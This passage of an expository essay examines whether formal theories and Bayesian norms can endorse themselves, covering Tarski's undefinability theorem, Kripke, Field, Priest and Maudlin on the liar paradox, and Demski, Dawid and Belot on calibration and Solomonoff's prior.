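If the conjecture is true, no counterexample turns up, so V has exactly the axioms of PA^ω, and adding Con(V) looks like an ordinary step up the sequence. But someone can recognise V as PA^ω only if they already know the conjecture is true. If the conjecture is false, V is inconsistent and the proof of the conjecture at the next stage is worthless. That proof therefore gives no independent reason to believe the conjecture, because the reasoner needed the conjecture to justify the choice of presentation. Pakhomov and colleagues observe that Feferman's original proof uses descriptions of the same sort, in increasingly complicated combinations.

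No single presentation proves every truth of arithmetic, because no consistent theory with mechanically recognisable axioms can. One can instead follow a path through the notations that logicians use for computable ordinals, proving different truths at different points along it. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) reports Feferman's result that some paths yield every arithmetical truth. However, no program could follow such a path, and none can be defined even if the definition may use a quantifier over sets of numbers. Feferman stressed that these results have limited epistemic significance.

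A reasoner can avoid Turing's method by using only natural presentations, which describe the ordering straightforwardly and build in no unrelated conjecture. Pakhomov and colleagues note that under such presentations, the number of stages needed to reach a theory does reflect the theory's strength. The reasoner must still judge that a presentation is natural and that it describes a genuine ordinal, in which no sequence of stages descends forever. The second judgement matters because the theory reached by iterating uniform soundness along an ordering proves a form of induction along it, and that induction can be false if the ordering contains an infinite descent. The theories at earlier stages do not in general justify this judgement, so a reasoner who moves up the sequence relies at each new infinite stage on a tool that the theories they already accept need not endorse.

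## Can the theory say what its own sentences mean?

ZFC can express the claim that it is consistent, though it cannot prove this unless it is inconsistent. People who defend set theory also rely on claims about what its sentences mean and whether they are true. But in the 1930s Alfred Tarski proved that a consistent theory of this kind cannot define truth for all of its own sentences.

### What a semantics contains

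A semantics for a formal language gives the conditions under which each of its sentences is true. It cannot list these one by one, because there are infinitely many sentences, so it begins with the simplest formulas and works upwards. Enayat (2026), in *Tarskian truth theories over set theory*, sets out the standard clauses. For the language of set theory they come to this:

- "x is a member of y" holds of two sets if the first is a member of the second, and "x = y" holds of them if they are the same set.
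- "Not A" holds if A does not.
- "A or B" holds if at least one of A and B does.
- "There is an x such that A(x)" holds if A(x) holds of at least one object.

Because of the last clause, logicians usually define *satisfaction*, the relation between a formula and the objects it holds of, before they define truth. In "there is an x such that x has no members", the part "x has no members" is neither true nor false until x stands for something.

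A formula True(x) in a theory's own language expresses truth only if the theory proves, for every sentence A,

True(A) ↔ A,

where True(A) applies the formula to the code number of A. "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and a formula that gave a different result for some sentence would express some property other than truth.

### Tarski's theorem

Let T be a theory with enough arithmetic for the diagonal lemma, which also gives the self-referential sentence in the proof of Löb's theorem. Suppose T has a formula True(x) that meets the requirement for every sentence in the language of T.

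1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence L such that T proves L ↔ not True(L). This is the *liar sentence*, which amounts to "this sentence is not true".
2. By the requirement, T proves True(L) ↔ L.
3. So T proves True(L) ↔ not True(L).
4. In classical logic no claim is equivalent to its own negation, so T is inconsistent.

A consistent T therefore has no such formula. A second version of the theorem is that no formula of the language picks out exactly the sentences that are true in the intended interpretation, whatever axioms the theory has. If one did, the liar sentence built from it would be true if and only if it was not true.

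Enayat proves, without using a self-referential sentence, that no formula can define satisfaction for the language it belongs to. Suppose a formula Sat(y, x) holds exactly when x satisfies the one-variable formula with code y. Let R(x) be the formula "not Sat(x, x)", and let r be its code. Then Sat(r, r) holds exactly when R(r) holds, which is exactly when Sat(r, r) does not. Enayat compares this to Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. The proof needs no arithmetic and works for any way of assigning codes to formulas. Willard's systems can verify their own consistency because they give up some arithmetic, but giving it up would not let them define satisfaction.

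However, Enayat notes that in some models of set theory, a formula can define the true sentences if it is allowed to refer to one particular object, such as the set of their codes. The formula does not cover sentences that refer to that object by name, and anyone using it would first have to know which object was the right one.

### Truth in the universe of sets

ZFC can define truth for any structure whose domain is a set. It proves that there is a set recording which formulas hold of which objects in the structure. ZFC's proof of Con(PA) relies on a definition of this kind. The method does not extend to sentences about all sets, because there is no set of all sets to serve as the domain.

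Azriel Levy showed how far ZFC can define truth in the whole universe of sets. The first level consists of formulas in which every quantifier ranges over the members of some given set, such as "every member of x is a member of y". Whether such a formula is true depends only on the given sets, their members, the members of those, and so on. Together these form a set, so ZFC can define truth for these formulas. Formulas at the next level put an unrestricted "there is" in front of a first-level formula, and ZFC defines them as true when some object satisfies the rest of the formula. Each further alternation between "for all" and "there is" adds a level, and for each level n there is a definition of truth.

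The liar sentence does not lead to a contradiction with these partial definitions. Let True_n be the definition for formulas of level n that begin with "there is", and let L be equivalent to "not True_n(L)". Because of the negation, L is outside the class that True_n covers, so True_n does not hold of L, and L is true. Tarski's theorem rules out a single formula that covers all the levels.

Väänänen, in *Second order logic, set theory and foundations of mathematics*, gives a reason why most mathematicians never notice the limit. V_α is the set of all sets built in fewer than α stages. For formulas whose quantifiers are nested no deeper than some fixed bound, truth in the universe agrees with truth in V_α for arbitrarily large α, and ZFC can define truth in V_α. Statements from most areas of mathematics concern only the sets built before stage ω + ω, but the statements of set theory are about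 sets of every size.

A philosopher who defends ZFC as a foundation wants to claim that all its axioms are true, and this claim does need truth at every level. ZFC has infinitely many axioms. The axiom schema of replacement, for example, gives one axiom for each formula, and formulas occur at every level. Each of these axioms states that if its formula assigns exactly one object to each member of a set, then those objects form a set. For any particular n, ZFC can state and prove that the axioms built from formulas up to level n are true, but no sentence of ZFC states that all the axioms are true.

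The table of tools lists "everything ZFC proves is true" as *not expressible*. By Tarski's theorem, this is correct for the claim as a single sentence. ZFC can still express the claim separately for each sentence S, as "if ZFC proves S, then S" (the soundness schema). But by Löb's theorem, it can prove such an instance only when it already proves S.

### Adding a truth predicate

A set theorist can add a new symbol, True, to the language and adopt the clauses for truth as axioms for it. The following argument then seems to prove that ZFC is consistent.

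1. All the axioms of ZFC are true.
2. The rules of logic lead only from truths to truths.
3. By induction on the length of proofs, everything ZFC proves is true.
4. "0 = 1" is not true, so ZFC does not prove it.

Whether the argument works depends on what else the new theory contains. Enayat collects the relevant results for ZF. Stanisław Krajewski showed that the clauses for truth alone prove nothing new about sets. Suppose the new symbol may also appear in the axioms of separation, which state that the members of a set that satisfy a formula form a set. This provides the induction needed for step 3, but the theory still proves nothing new about sets. The same is true if one instead adds step 1, the claim that all the axioms of ZF are true. With both additions, the theory proves Con(ZF).

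Proving that set theory is consistent therefore takes more than the meaning of "true". It also takes the claim that the axioms are true and permission to use that word in inductive arguments, which a checker should list as separate tools. For PA, adding to the clauses the claim that logical proofs lead only from truths to truths is enough to prove Con(PA), but the same addition to the clauses for ZF has no new consequences for sets.

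Enayat also measures how much one gains by adding an axiom that all theorems of ZFC are true. The resulting theory proves exactly those sentences about sets that one can prove by starting with ZFC and adding, any finite number of times, a reflection principle asserting that the theory reached so far is sound. A truth predicate with this axiom therefore gives a set theorist the results of all these finite extensions at once.

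The extended theory has the same gap, because its truth predicate does not apply to the new sentences that contain the word "True". Tarski's theorem holds for the extended theory as well as for ZFC, so stating that all of the extended theory's theorems are true requires another truth predicate in another language.

Jones (2002), in *The liar and the semantics of set theory (expansion)*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, distinguishes three possibilities. The series of languages might never end. There might be a universal language that can give the semantics of every coherent language, including itself. Or there might be one or more languages of maximal strength whose semantics no language can define. Jones hopes for a universal language and would otherwise accept the endless series. The third possibility seems odd to him because it implies a definite point at which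 informal explanation is the only choice.

People already explain ZFC informally. Väänänen argues that they cannot do so from outside mathematics, because any framework for proving results about mathematical language would itself contain a lot of mathematics. Logicians can define formal languages and prove theorems about their semantics, but they can only observe, not prove, how well those languages match the one mathematicians use.

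### Urai on rational acceptance

Tarski's theorem is about truth, and a theory of rationality might seem able to avoid it by talking only about what it is rational to accept. Ken Urai, an economist at Osaka University, argues that a similar result applies there. Urai (2002), in *Why there isn't a complete description of the human society, I*, imagines an agent whose view of the world is a formal theory at least as strong as a basic theory of sets, B. A formula P(x) of B means that the sentence with code x is rationally acceptable to the agent. Urai assumes that the theorems of B are acceptable, and that if A → C and A are acceptable, so is C. Urai then considers two further properties:

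- *Logical consistency*: the agent never accepts both a sentence and its negation.
- *Introspective completeness*: if A is acceptable, it is also acceptable that A is acceptable.

Now take a sentence Q equivalent to P(not Q), so that Q amounts to "my negation is acceptable".

1. Suppose that "not Q" is acceptable. By introspective completeness, P(not Q) is acceptable too. That is equivalent to Q, so Q is acceptable, which violates consistency.
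2. So if P has both properties, "not Q" is not acceptable.
3. If the agent accepts that P has both properties, the agent can follow this argument and accept that "not Q" is not acceptable.
4. But "'not Q' is not acceptable" is equivalent to "not Q". So the agent accepts "not Q", contrary to step 2.

So an agent whose standard of acceptance has both properties cannot rationally accept that the standard has them. If B proves that P has both properties, B is inconsistent. Tarski's theorem is the special case in which "acceptable" means "true".

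Urai concludes from this that the people in an economic model, who are described as rational, must trust in their own rational choices and those of others without knowing what rationality is. The theorem supports a narrower conclusion. If PA is consistent, provability in PA has both properties, since the second is one of the derivability conditions. PA also defines this notion exactly, but cannot prove that it is consistent. An agent could therefore have a complete definition of its own standard of acceptance and still be unable to accept, by that standard, that the standard is consistent. A theory of rational acceptance with this gap can still describe what it counts as rational.

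### A hierarchy of languages

Tarski's contradiction arises when a truth predicate applies to every sentence of its own language, satisfies True(A) ↔ A throughout, and obeys classical logic. Tarski gave up the idea that a language contains its own truth predicate. Kripke's *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975) describes the resulting series of languages. The first has no truth predicate. The second adds "true₁" for sentences of the first, the third adds "true₂" for sentences of the second, and so on. The sentence "this sentence is not true₁" belongs to the second language, so "true₁" does not apply to it. It is therefore not true₁, which makes it true₂.

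This works well for formal languages, but Kripke argues that it does not fit ordinary talk about truth. His example is from the Watergate scandal. John Dean, a former lawyer to President Nixon, asserts that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon asserts the same of Dean. Each means to include the other's assertion. In Tarski's hierarchy they cannot both do so, because a sentence can be about the truth only of sentences at lower levels. Yet both assertions can have clear truth values. If Dean has said at least one other thing about Watergate that is true, Nixon's assertion is false. If everything else Nixon has said about Watergate is false too, Dean's assertion is then true.

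A defender can reply that the word "true" is ambiguous and that speakers attach a level to it without noticing. Kripke answers that speakers often don't know which level they need. In his Nixon example, the level depends on what Nixon said and on what the people Nixon was talking about said.

The usual test for a solution to the liar is a *strengthened liar*, a new paradoxical sentence built from the solution's own vocabulary. The natural candidate for the hierarchy is "this sentence is not true at any level". The defender replies that no language in the series contains this sentence, because no truth predicate covers every level. That blocks the paradox, but the theory of the hierarchy includes the claim that every language in the series gets its truth predicate from a later one, and this claim is also about all the levels. The view that all correct thinking takes place somewhere in the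 hierarchy therefore cannot be stated at any level of it.

### Kripke's fixed points

Kripke wanted a single truth predicate that applies to sentences containing it. He also argued that no rule of grammar could filter out the paradoxical sentences, because whether a sentence is paradoxical can depend on the facts. Suppose Jones's only remark about Watergate is that most of Nixon's assertions about it are false. Suppose also that half of Nixon's other assertions about Watergate are true and half are false, and that his one remaining assertion is that everything Jones says about Watergate is true. Then Jones's ordinary remark is true if and only if it is false.

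The construction lets some sentences lack a truth value. At any stage, the word "true" applies to some sentences, does not apply to others, and is undefined for the rest. Kripke uses the logician Stephen Kleene's rules for sentences with parts that lack a value. "A or B" is true if either part is true, even if the other has no value. It is false if both parts are false, and otherwise it has no value. "Not A" has no value if A has none. "There is" works like a long "or".

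At stage 0, "true" is undefined for every sentence. At each later stage, it applies to the sentences that were true at the stage before and fails to apply to those that were false. Suppose a newspaper printed the sentence "snow is white", and let N be "some sentence printed in the newspaper is true".

| Stage | Of these sentences, "true" applies to | N | "N is true" | The liar, "this sentence is not true" |
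|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No value | No value | No value |
| 1 | "Snow is white" | True | No value | No value |
| 2 | "Snow is white", N | True | True | No value |
| 3 | "Snow is white", N, "N is true" | True | True | No value |

"Snow is white" is true from the start, because it does not contain the word "true". N therefore becomes true at stage 1, and "N is true" becomes true at stage 2. The liar never gets a value, because "true" would first have to be defined for the liar itself, which requires the liar to have had a value at the stage before.

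Under Kleene's rules, a sentence that has gained a value keeps it when further sentences gain theirs. The process can therefore continue past all the finite stages by combining the results of earlier stages. Because the sentences form a set, the process must eventually stop adding new ones. Kripke calls the stage at which nothing changes a *fixed point*. Sentences that receive a value in this process are *grounded*, and the rest are ungrounded. At the fixed point, as Wintein (2011) puts it, a sentence has the same status as the sentence that calls it true: both are true, both are false, or both are ungrounded. "This sentence is true" is also ungrounded, but it is not paradoxical, because one could consistently stipulate that it is true or that it is false.

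Kripke's construction gives the language its own truth predicate and lets the facts determine the levels of Dean's and Nixon's assertions, but the resulting logic is weak. "If the liar is true, then the liar is true" has no value under Kleene's rules, so not even every sentence of the form "if A, then A" is true in the language. The construction also starts with a language whose variables range over a set, so it does not directly provide a truth predicate for the whole universe of sets.

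The strengthened liar exposes a more serious problem. Kripke's theory implies that the liar is not true, because the liar never receives a value. But "the liar is not true" is the liar itself, so it has no value in the language. If one adds a word that means "lacks a value", the sentence "this sentence is false or lacks a value" produces a contradiction, because if it lacks a value, then what it states is the case and it should be true. Kripke, aware of this, treats "undefined" as the absence of a truth value and carries out the whole investigation in a classical metalanguage, where one can state that the liar is not true. He accepts that some of the hierarchy remains, since the theory's description of the liar belongs to that metalanguage. He did not present the theory as the final account of truth, and he asked readers to judge it by its mathematical interest and by how many intuitions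 it captures. A checker would find a gap in the theory only if someone claimed that Kripke's language was adequate for all reasoning, including Kripke's own.

### Field and the law of excluded middle

Hartry Field, in *Saving Truth from Paradox* (2008), tries to avoid relying on a metalanguage that can express more than the language it describes. He keeps the requirement True(A) ↔ A for every sentence, including the liar sentence L, so the theory still proves True(L) ↔ not True(L). Classical logic derives a contradiction from this by assuming that L is either true or not true. Field refuses to assert that assumption, but he does not deny it either, because denying "L or not L" would mean asserting both "not L" and its negation.

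The conditional is the difficult part, because Kleene's rules leave even A ↔ A without a value when A has none. Field therefore adds a new conditional and constructs a model in stages. Each stage holds the values of the conditionals constant and builds a Kripke fixed point. The next stage revises the value of each conditional "if A, then B" by comparing the values of A and B reached so far. The conditional is true if, from some stage onwards, A is never closer to truth than B. The result is a consistent theory in which all the biconditionals hold. However, the new conditional cannot obey every classical law. Field has to give up the rule leading from "if A, then if A then B" to "if A, then B", because otherwise one could use the sentence "if this sentence is true, then 0 = 1" to prove that 0 = 1.

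Field cannot assert that the liar sentence is not true, because that claim is the liar sentence itself. He instead uses the new conditional to define an operator, "determinately", and asserts that the liar is not determinately true. This operator allows a strengthened liar, "this sentence is not determinately true". Field declines to apply excluded middle to the claim that this sentence is determinately true, and asserts only that it is not determinately determinately true. The next liar requires three "determinately"s, and the series continues through infinitely many levels. Critics object that this is another hierarchy, and ask about a sentence that denies its own determinate truth at every level. Field answers that all the operators belong to the same language, and that no operator combining them all behaves as the paradox requires.

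Another objection is that the paradox returns with the sentence "this sentence does not have the highest value", where the values are those that Field's model assigns to sentences using classical mathematics. Field replies that having the highest value in the model is not the same as being true, because the model's domain is a set, whereas the theory is supposed to be about all sets. He uses the model to prove that the theory is consistent, not to explain what its sentences mean. The reply seems right about the paradox, but it leaves the theory without an exact account of its own semantics in classical terms. Field also gives up the claim that valid inferences always preserve truth. If the theory could prove that its axioms are true and that its rules preserve truth, it could prove its own consistency by induction on the length of proofs, which Gödel's theorem rules out for a consistent theory.

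### Priest and true contradictions

Graham Priest's *In Contradiction* (1987) accepts the argument that the liar sentence is both true and not true. In classical logic a contradiction implies everything, so Priest uses a logic in which a sentence may be true only, false only, or both. An inference is valid if the conclusion is at least true whenever all the premises are. Suppose A is both true and false, and B is false only. Then A and "not A" are both at least true, but B is not, so B does not follow from them.

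Much ordinary reasoning becomes less secure as a result. People infer B from "A or B" and "not A". This inference is invalid in general, because with the same A and B both premises are at least true and the conclusion is not. Priest replies that contradictions are rare, and that using the inference by default is reasonable where nothing suggests a contradiction.

The strengthened liar is a problem for Kripke but not for Priest, who accepts that the liar is true and also not true. Priest can therefore hope to state the semantics of a language inside that language. Critics look for a sentence he cannot accept, such as "this sentence is false only". He can accept that contradiction too, which leads to another complaint. When Priest asserts that a sentence is not true, he does not rule out that it is also true, so it is hard to see how he can disagree with anyone. He answers that one can *reject*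 a sentence, which is different from accepting its negation. A liar about rejection then seems possible: "it is not rational to accept this sentence". Priest regards such cases as genuine dilemmas, in which a person violates some norm of reason whatever they do.

A theory of Priest's kind could endorse the sentence "everything I prove is true" without the difficulty Tarski raised. But the endorsement would give less assurance than a set theorist usually wants, because some of the theorems could be false as well as true.

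### Maudlin's untrue theory

Tim Maudlin's *Truth and Paradox* (2004) openly admits a gap in its theory of truth. In *Reflective Bayesianism*, Demski cites the book as an extreme example of a philosopher relying on principles that the theory being defended does not support. Maudlin reaches this position from his main postulate, which Lee (2004) explains in a review of the book: truth and falsity always come from the world. What Maudlin calls boundary sentences get their truth values directly from facts that have nothing to do with truth or meaning, and every other sentence must ultimately get its value from them. The liar sentence traces back only to itself, so it is ungrounded and neither true nor false.

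It follows that the liar is not true. But the sentence "the liar is not true" is the liar, so by Maudlin's theory it is not true either. Neither is the claim that the liar is ungrounded, nor are other central claims in the book. Maudlin accepts this. He separates truth from *permissibility* and proposes rules for asserting sentences that are not true. Under these rules, one may assert that an ungrounded sentence is not true, but not that it is true or that it is false.

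These rules allow Maudlin to state his theory, but Lee points out serious drawbacks. People ordinarily assume that asserting a sentence is the same as claiming that it is true, and Maudlin has to deny this. On his theory, "All true sentences are true" is ungrounded and so not true. Valid inferences can also lead from permissible assertions to impermissible ones. For example, "the liar is not true" validly implies that "the liar is not true" is true, but one may assert only the premise. Maudlin's explanation is that valid rules preserve truth, and this premise is not true.

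The claim that the rules preserve truth seems to lead to a contradiction. Call this claim C, and let D be the sentence "D cannot be derived from C by the rules". If C is true and D can be derived from C, then D is true, so D cannot be derived from C. Given C, then, D cannot be derived from C. But that is what D states, so we seem to have derived D from C. Maudlin concludes that it is appropriate to assert C even though it leads to a contradiction, and thinks it reasonable to accept this in order to have a clear and consistent semantics. Lee thinks it counts against the postulate.

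Lee prefers the revision theory of Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap, which keeps classical logic and treats truth as a concept with a circular definition. The method is to guess which sentences are true, then use the definition to revise the guess, indefinitely. The liar sentence alternates between true and not true, while ordinary sentences settle on one value. Lee holds that the theory can handle strengthened liars in a similar way. Whether it can is less clear if the language can also describe the revision process, since "this sentence does not settle on true" then raises the question again.

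Permissibility leads to its own paradox. Let W be the sentence "the rules do not permit anyone to assert W". If the rules permit someone to assert W, then W is false, so they permit someone to assert a falsehood. If they do not, then W is true, so they forbid everyone to assert a truth. Good rules of assertion should do neither. Calling W ungrounded does not help, because the rules either permit someone to assert W or they do not, and either way W is true or false. The argument applies to any set of rules, so Maudlin cannot avoid the paradox by revising his. He concedes this, but says there is no dishonor in a defeat that is logically unavoidable.

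## Does a theory of degrees of belief endorse its own rules?

The test for probabilism and conditionalisation is whether an agent who obeys both norms would choose to keep obeying them, judging by its own credences about how well various ways of forming beliefs would work. These norms need a different test because the theorems of Gödel and Tarski do not apply directly to them.

### What the norms require

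Probabilism requires an agent to have credence 1 in every logical truth. It also requires credence 1 in every truth of arithmetic if those truths hold in every possibility the agent considers.

*Radical Probabilism*, an earlier essay by Demski, breaks conditionalisation down into three assumptions:

- *Empiricism*: observations are the only reason to change credences.
- *Dogmatism of perception*: after observing E, the agent gives E credence 1.
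- *Rigidity*: observing E does not change any credence conditional on E.

The last two imply the rule. Once E has credence 1, the new credence in X equals the new credence in X given E, which by rigidity equals the old credence in X given E. Empiricism is the further claim that no other change is rational.

In *Reflective Bayesianism*, Demski describes five beliefs that could justify reasoning this way. He doesn't claim that anyone holds them literally, but he thinks they influenced Bayesians in the background.

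### "My prior is best"

The simplest justification is that one's own prior is the best available. Taken to an extreme, this means that the prior gives the actual frequencies of possible universes. Demski regards this as confusing one's beliefs with the world. A better argument, which uses a measure of accuracy, supports a weaker claim.

The Brier score penalises a credence of x in a claim by (1 − x)² if the claim is true and by x² if it is false. An agent whose own credence is p expects a credence of x to incur the penalty

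p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

This is smallest when x = p. For example, an agent with credence 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.21 from its own credence and 0.25 from a credence of 0.9. The same holds for a set of credences if one adds up the penalties. A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if, as here, every coherent agent expects its own credences to do better than any others.

So a coherent agent expects its own credences to receive a lower penalty than any alternative that someone writes out in full. But every other coherent agent expects the same of its own credences. If one agent has credence 0.7 in a claim and another has 0.4, each expects the other's penalty to be 0.09 higher than its own. The result therefore gives no reason to think one prior is better than another.

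It also fails for credences that the agent cannot write out. Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 that a certain large number is prime. A program tests the number and outputs 1 if it finds the number prime and 0 if not, and the agent believes that the program is right 99% of the time. The agent expects a penalty of 0.25 from its own credence. If it adopted the program's output as its credence, it would expect a penalty of 0.01, because the penalty would be 0 when the program is right and 1 when the program is wrong.

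This does not contradict the formula, which treats x as a fixed number. The agent would expect a penalty of 0.5 from a credence fixed at either 0 or 1. It expects a lower penalty from "whatever this program outputs" because the output varies with the truth. One commenter objected that such a program is not a probability distribution. Demski agreed that he should have distinguished distributions from descriptions of them, but the agent can still prefer to use the program's output in place of its own credence. Similarly, people often believe that an expert knows more than they do without knowing what the expert thinks.

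### "Thinking alone yields no information"

A Bayesian might reply that running the program is just another observation. If it outputs 1, the agent conditionalises on this and moves to credence 0.99. This is a good reply when the program runs on someone else's computer and the agent reads the result from a screen.

It works less well if the agent does the calculation itself. The output then follows from the program by arithmetic alone, so if the same arithmetic holds in every possibility the agent considers, its credence that the number is prime should already be 0 or 1. An agent with credence 0.5 either violates probabilism or treats some arithmetical falsehoods as possible. In both cases it can improve its credences without observing anything outside itself.

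Demski's second assumption denies this. Someone who holds it can accept that other people have better credences, but believes that thinking cannot reproduce any of their expertise. Demski sees no way to justify the assumption except for an agent with unlimited computing power, which would have nothing left to work out. For anyone else it seems plainly false. The first reading of the norms classed revising credences after a calculation as a rejected tool. That classification still holds if the norm permits change only by conditionalisation, even though the agent's own credences favour the revision.

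Demski finds the same assumption in an argument about updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that is best according to its prior. The argument is that such an agent would never want to change itself, because no other policy could do better by that prior. This assumes that other policies cannot draw on further information about the world. A version of the agent that thought for longer could have such information, so the agent might prefer to become that version. The argument also assumes that the agent knows what it will do. If it has not worked this out, it may prefer to commit to a decent policy now.

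### "The truth is among my hypotheses"

The third assumption, *realizability*, helps more than the first two, because an agent who conditionalises usually finds the truth if it is among their hypotheses.

*Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) reviews results by the statistician David Freedman about repeatable chance processes, such as tossing a coin or rolling a die. When there are finitely many possible outcomes, an agent can expect to converge on the true chances if its prior gives positive credence to every neighbourhood of them, however small. When there are infinitely many, some priors meet this condition and still lead the agent to become ever more confident of a particular false hypothesis.

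A defender of realizability might argue that the universe is intelligible. Demski distinguishes three versions of this claim: everything real is computable, everything real has a description in ZFC, or everything real has some mathematical description. He used to accept the third. He now thinks there is good evidence for it, but that it is a contingent claim about the world, which a theory of rationality cannot take for granted. It is also much weaker than what the agent needs, which is a hypothesis it can use to make predictions.

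The norms do not mention realizability, but an agent that obeys them may still be certain of it. If its credences in the hypotheses on its list sum to 1, it has credence 1 that the truth is on the list. Conditionalisation never lowers a credence of 1, so no observation can make the agent less certain. The same would be true of a different list. The agent could add the hypothesis "none of the above", but conditionalisation requires a probability for the data given each hypothesis, and "none of the above" does not determine one.

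### "One of my hypotheses is best"

A weaker assumption is that one of the hypotheses predicts better than the rest, even if none of them is true. Demski finds this much more plausible and thinks it has most of the same benefits. But it can fail in a very simple case.

An agent watches a fair coin and considers only two hypotheses: that the chance of heads is 2/3, and that it is 1/3. It starts with credence 0.5 in each. Heads is twice as likely on the first hypothesis as on the second, so each head doubles the odds in favour of the first. Each tail halves them. After any number of flips, the odds are

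2^(heads − tails) to 1 in favour of the first hypothesis.

After 100 flips of a fair coin, the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails has a standard deviation of 10. A difference of 10 gives odds of 1,024 to 1 between the two false hypotheses, so the agent will typically be very confident of one of them. The odds are at least this extreme in about 37% of runs. After 10,000 flips the standard deviation is 100, and a difference of 100 gives odds of about 10^30 to 1.

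The agent never settles on one hypothesis. The difference between the number of heads and the number of tails follows a random walk that returns to zero infinitely often. Each time it does, the agent is back at credence 0.5 in each hypothesis, and the next flip moves it to 2/3 in one of them. This makes its predictions less accurate. When it is nearly certain that the chance of heads is 2/3, its expected Brier penalty on the next flip of a fair coin is about 0.278, compared with 0.25 for someone who gives heads credence 0.5. The agent would do better to stop updating and stay evenly divided between the two hypotheses, or better still to add the fair coin to its hypotheses.

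Demski presents this as a case in which a simple Bayesian can prefer a non-Bayesian update, but that is true only if the agent has doubts that its two hypotheses do not represent. On either hypothesis, the frequency of heads settles at 2/3 or 1/3, so an agent with no other credences gives zero credence to the sequences a fair coin would produce. It therefore believes that conditionalisation will find the truth, and has no reason to do anything else. The agent's own credences favour a different method in the example of the prime number, whereas here they support conditionalisation, but that support is worthless because they rule out a fair coin from the start.

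In *Radical Probabilism*, Demski imagines a debate in which a defender of conditionalisation gives this reply and then suggests a better prior. Laplace's rule, for instance, gives heads a credence of (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r heads in n flips, and this works for a coin of any bias. The opponent proposes a sequence with 5 heads, then 25 tails, then 125 heads, and so on, which makes the forecasts swing between about 1/6 and 5/6 forever. The defender can add a hypothesis for that pattern, and the opponent can look for another. Demski is unsure who would win, but suspects that any prior immune to such examples would be either foolish or impossible to compute.

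### Solomonoff's prior

A famous attempt to end this contest is a prior proposed by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. Its predictions are a weighted average of those made by every computer program that predicts a sequence of bits, with more weight on shorter programs. The strong form of realizability would mean that the universe is computable, while the weak form requires only that some program is best at predicting it.

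The average is not one of these programs. The proof uses an adversary that Belot (2013) describes in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* when discussing weather forecasts.

1. Suppose that a program M computes the weighted average.
2. Construct a sequence one bit at a time. If M gives less than 0.5 to the next bit being 1, make it 1. Otherwise make it 0. M then never gives more than 0.5 to the bit that actually comes next.
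3. Another program can generate this sequence by running M. That program predicts every bit with certainty, and it has some positive weight w in the average.
4. The average therefore gives the first n bits a probability of at least w, however large n is.
5. But by step 2, M gives them a probability of at most 1/2^n, which eventually falls below w. So M does not compute the average.

An agent that uses Solomonoff's prior therefore never considers the hypothesis that a predictor exactly like itself is the best one. If everything physically real is computable, as some argue in defense of the prior, then nothing in the world can follow the method they recommend. One can treat the prior as an ideal for computers to approximate, but each approximation is computable and so has its own adversary.

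### "I am calibrated, or will become so"

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events happen as often as their forecasts imply, so that it rains on 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Demski treats this as a modest substitute for truth. For the sequence 010101..., someone who always gives 1 a credence of 0.5 is calibrated and someone who always gives it 1/3 is not, but a much better forecast than 0.5 is available. Calibration offers some protection in decisions, since a calibrated bettor could not do better simply by becoming more or less cautious.

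Bayesians are certain that they will be calibrated in the long run. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, considers a forecaster who gives a credence for rain each day and learns the result the next day. Some of these days are selected by a rule, which can be any rule that uses only information available when the forecaster makes the forecast. Let p be the proportion of the days selected so far on which it rained, and let f be the average forecast for those days. Dawid proves that a coherent forecaster gives credence 1 to the claim that if the rule goes on selecting days forever, the difference between p and f tends to 0. For example, the forecaster is certain that if infinitely many days have forecasts close to 30%, it will rain on close to 30% of those days in the long run.

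The proof starts by giving each day a score of 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Given everything the forecaster knows beforehand, the expected difference between the score and the forecast is zero, because the forecast is the forecaster's expectation of the score. If the difference on the nth chosen day is divided by n, the result has variance at most 1/(4n²). These variances have a finite sum, so the running total of the divided differences converges with probability 1. A standard lemma then implies that the average difference tends to 0.

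The proof uses only the forecaster's own probabilities and assumes only that they are coherent. In a published comment on the article, the statistician Joseph Kadane mentions a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent, so the theorem applies to them. It also applies to the agent with two hypotheses about the coin, who gives heads a probability of nearly 2/3 for long stretches in which heads comes up half the time.

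Dawid found the result disturbing. Suppose that over many days, 80% of the temperatures turn out to be higher than the forecaster's median estimate, the value that the forecaster thinks the temperature is equally likely to be above or below. Raising the estimates seems sensible. But the forecaster had already considered the earlier errors when making each new estimate, and still gave credence 0.5 to the temperature being higher. Dawid concludes that a forecaster who recalibrates such forecasts is incoherent. He also holds that one should never give zero credence to a possibility worth taking seriously, and miscalibration is such a possibility. His confidence that coherence is always the right standard was therefore "shaken". He recommends treating one's own credences like a statistical model and replacing them if they fail badly, but admits that nothing guarantees that this will improve matters.

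Kadane was less worried. He pointed out that no finite run of bad forecasts contradicts a claim about the infinite long run. He also argued that a forecaster with a complete prior would already have decided how to respond to every possible run of data, and so have no reason to change course. But he noted that no human could write down such a prior. His defence therefore seems to cover only the ideal forecaster, and actual forecasters still need to know what to do about bad results.

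Demski's best argument for the fifth assumption is that people can look at a chart of their past forecasts and adjust. Demski thinks this may be a legitimate non-Bayesian update, but Dawid considers it incoherent. The theory endorses "I am calibrated" with complete certainty, yet forbids the most obvious way of becoming calibrated. Dawid does identify a case in which Bayesian forecasts are calibrated, but it again assumes realizability, meaning that the forecaster's model contains the true distribution and the prior does not exclude it.

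### Belot's charge of arrogance

Dawid doubted that any coherent prior could avoid miscalibration altogether by accounting for its own record, though he did not rule it out. Oakes (1985) proved that none can. An adversary can make any forecaster miscalibrated by making it snow exactly when the forecast probability of snow is below 0.5.

Gordon Belot, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, argues that such failures are typical. Imagine two players who take turns extending a record of snowy and snowless days, each adding as many days as they like. On every turn, the second player copies Oakes's adversary until the average error is at least 0.25 on either the days with forecasts of 0.5 or more or the days with lower forecasts. The error reaches this level infinitely often whatever the first player does, so the forecaster is not calibrated on the resulting infinite sequence. Topologists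 count a set of sequences as negligibly small, or *meagre*, if the second player can always keep the result out of it. Every forecaster is therefore calibrated only on a meagre set of sequences.

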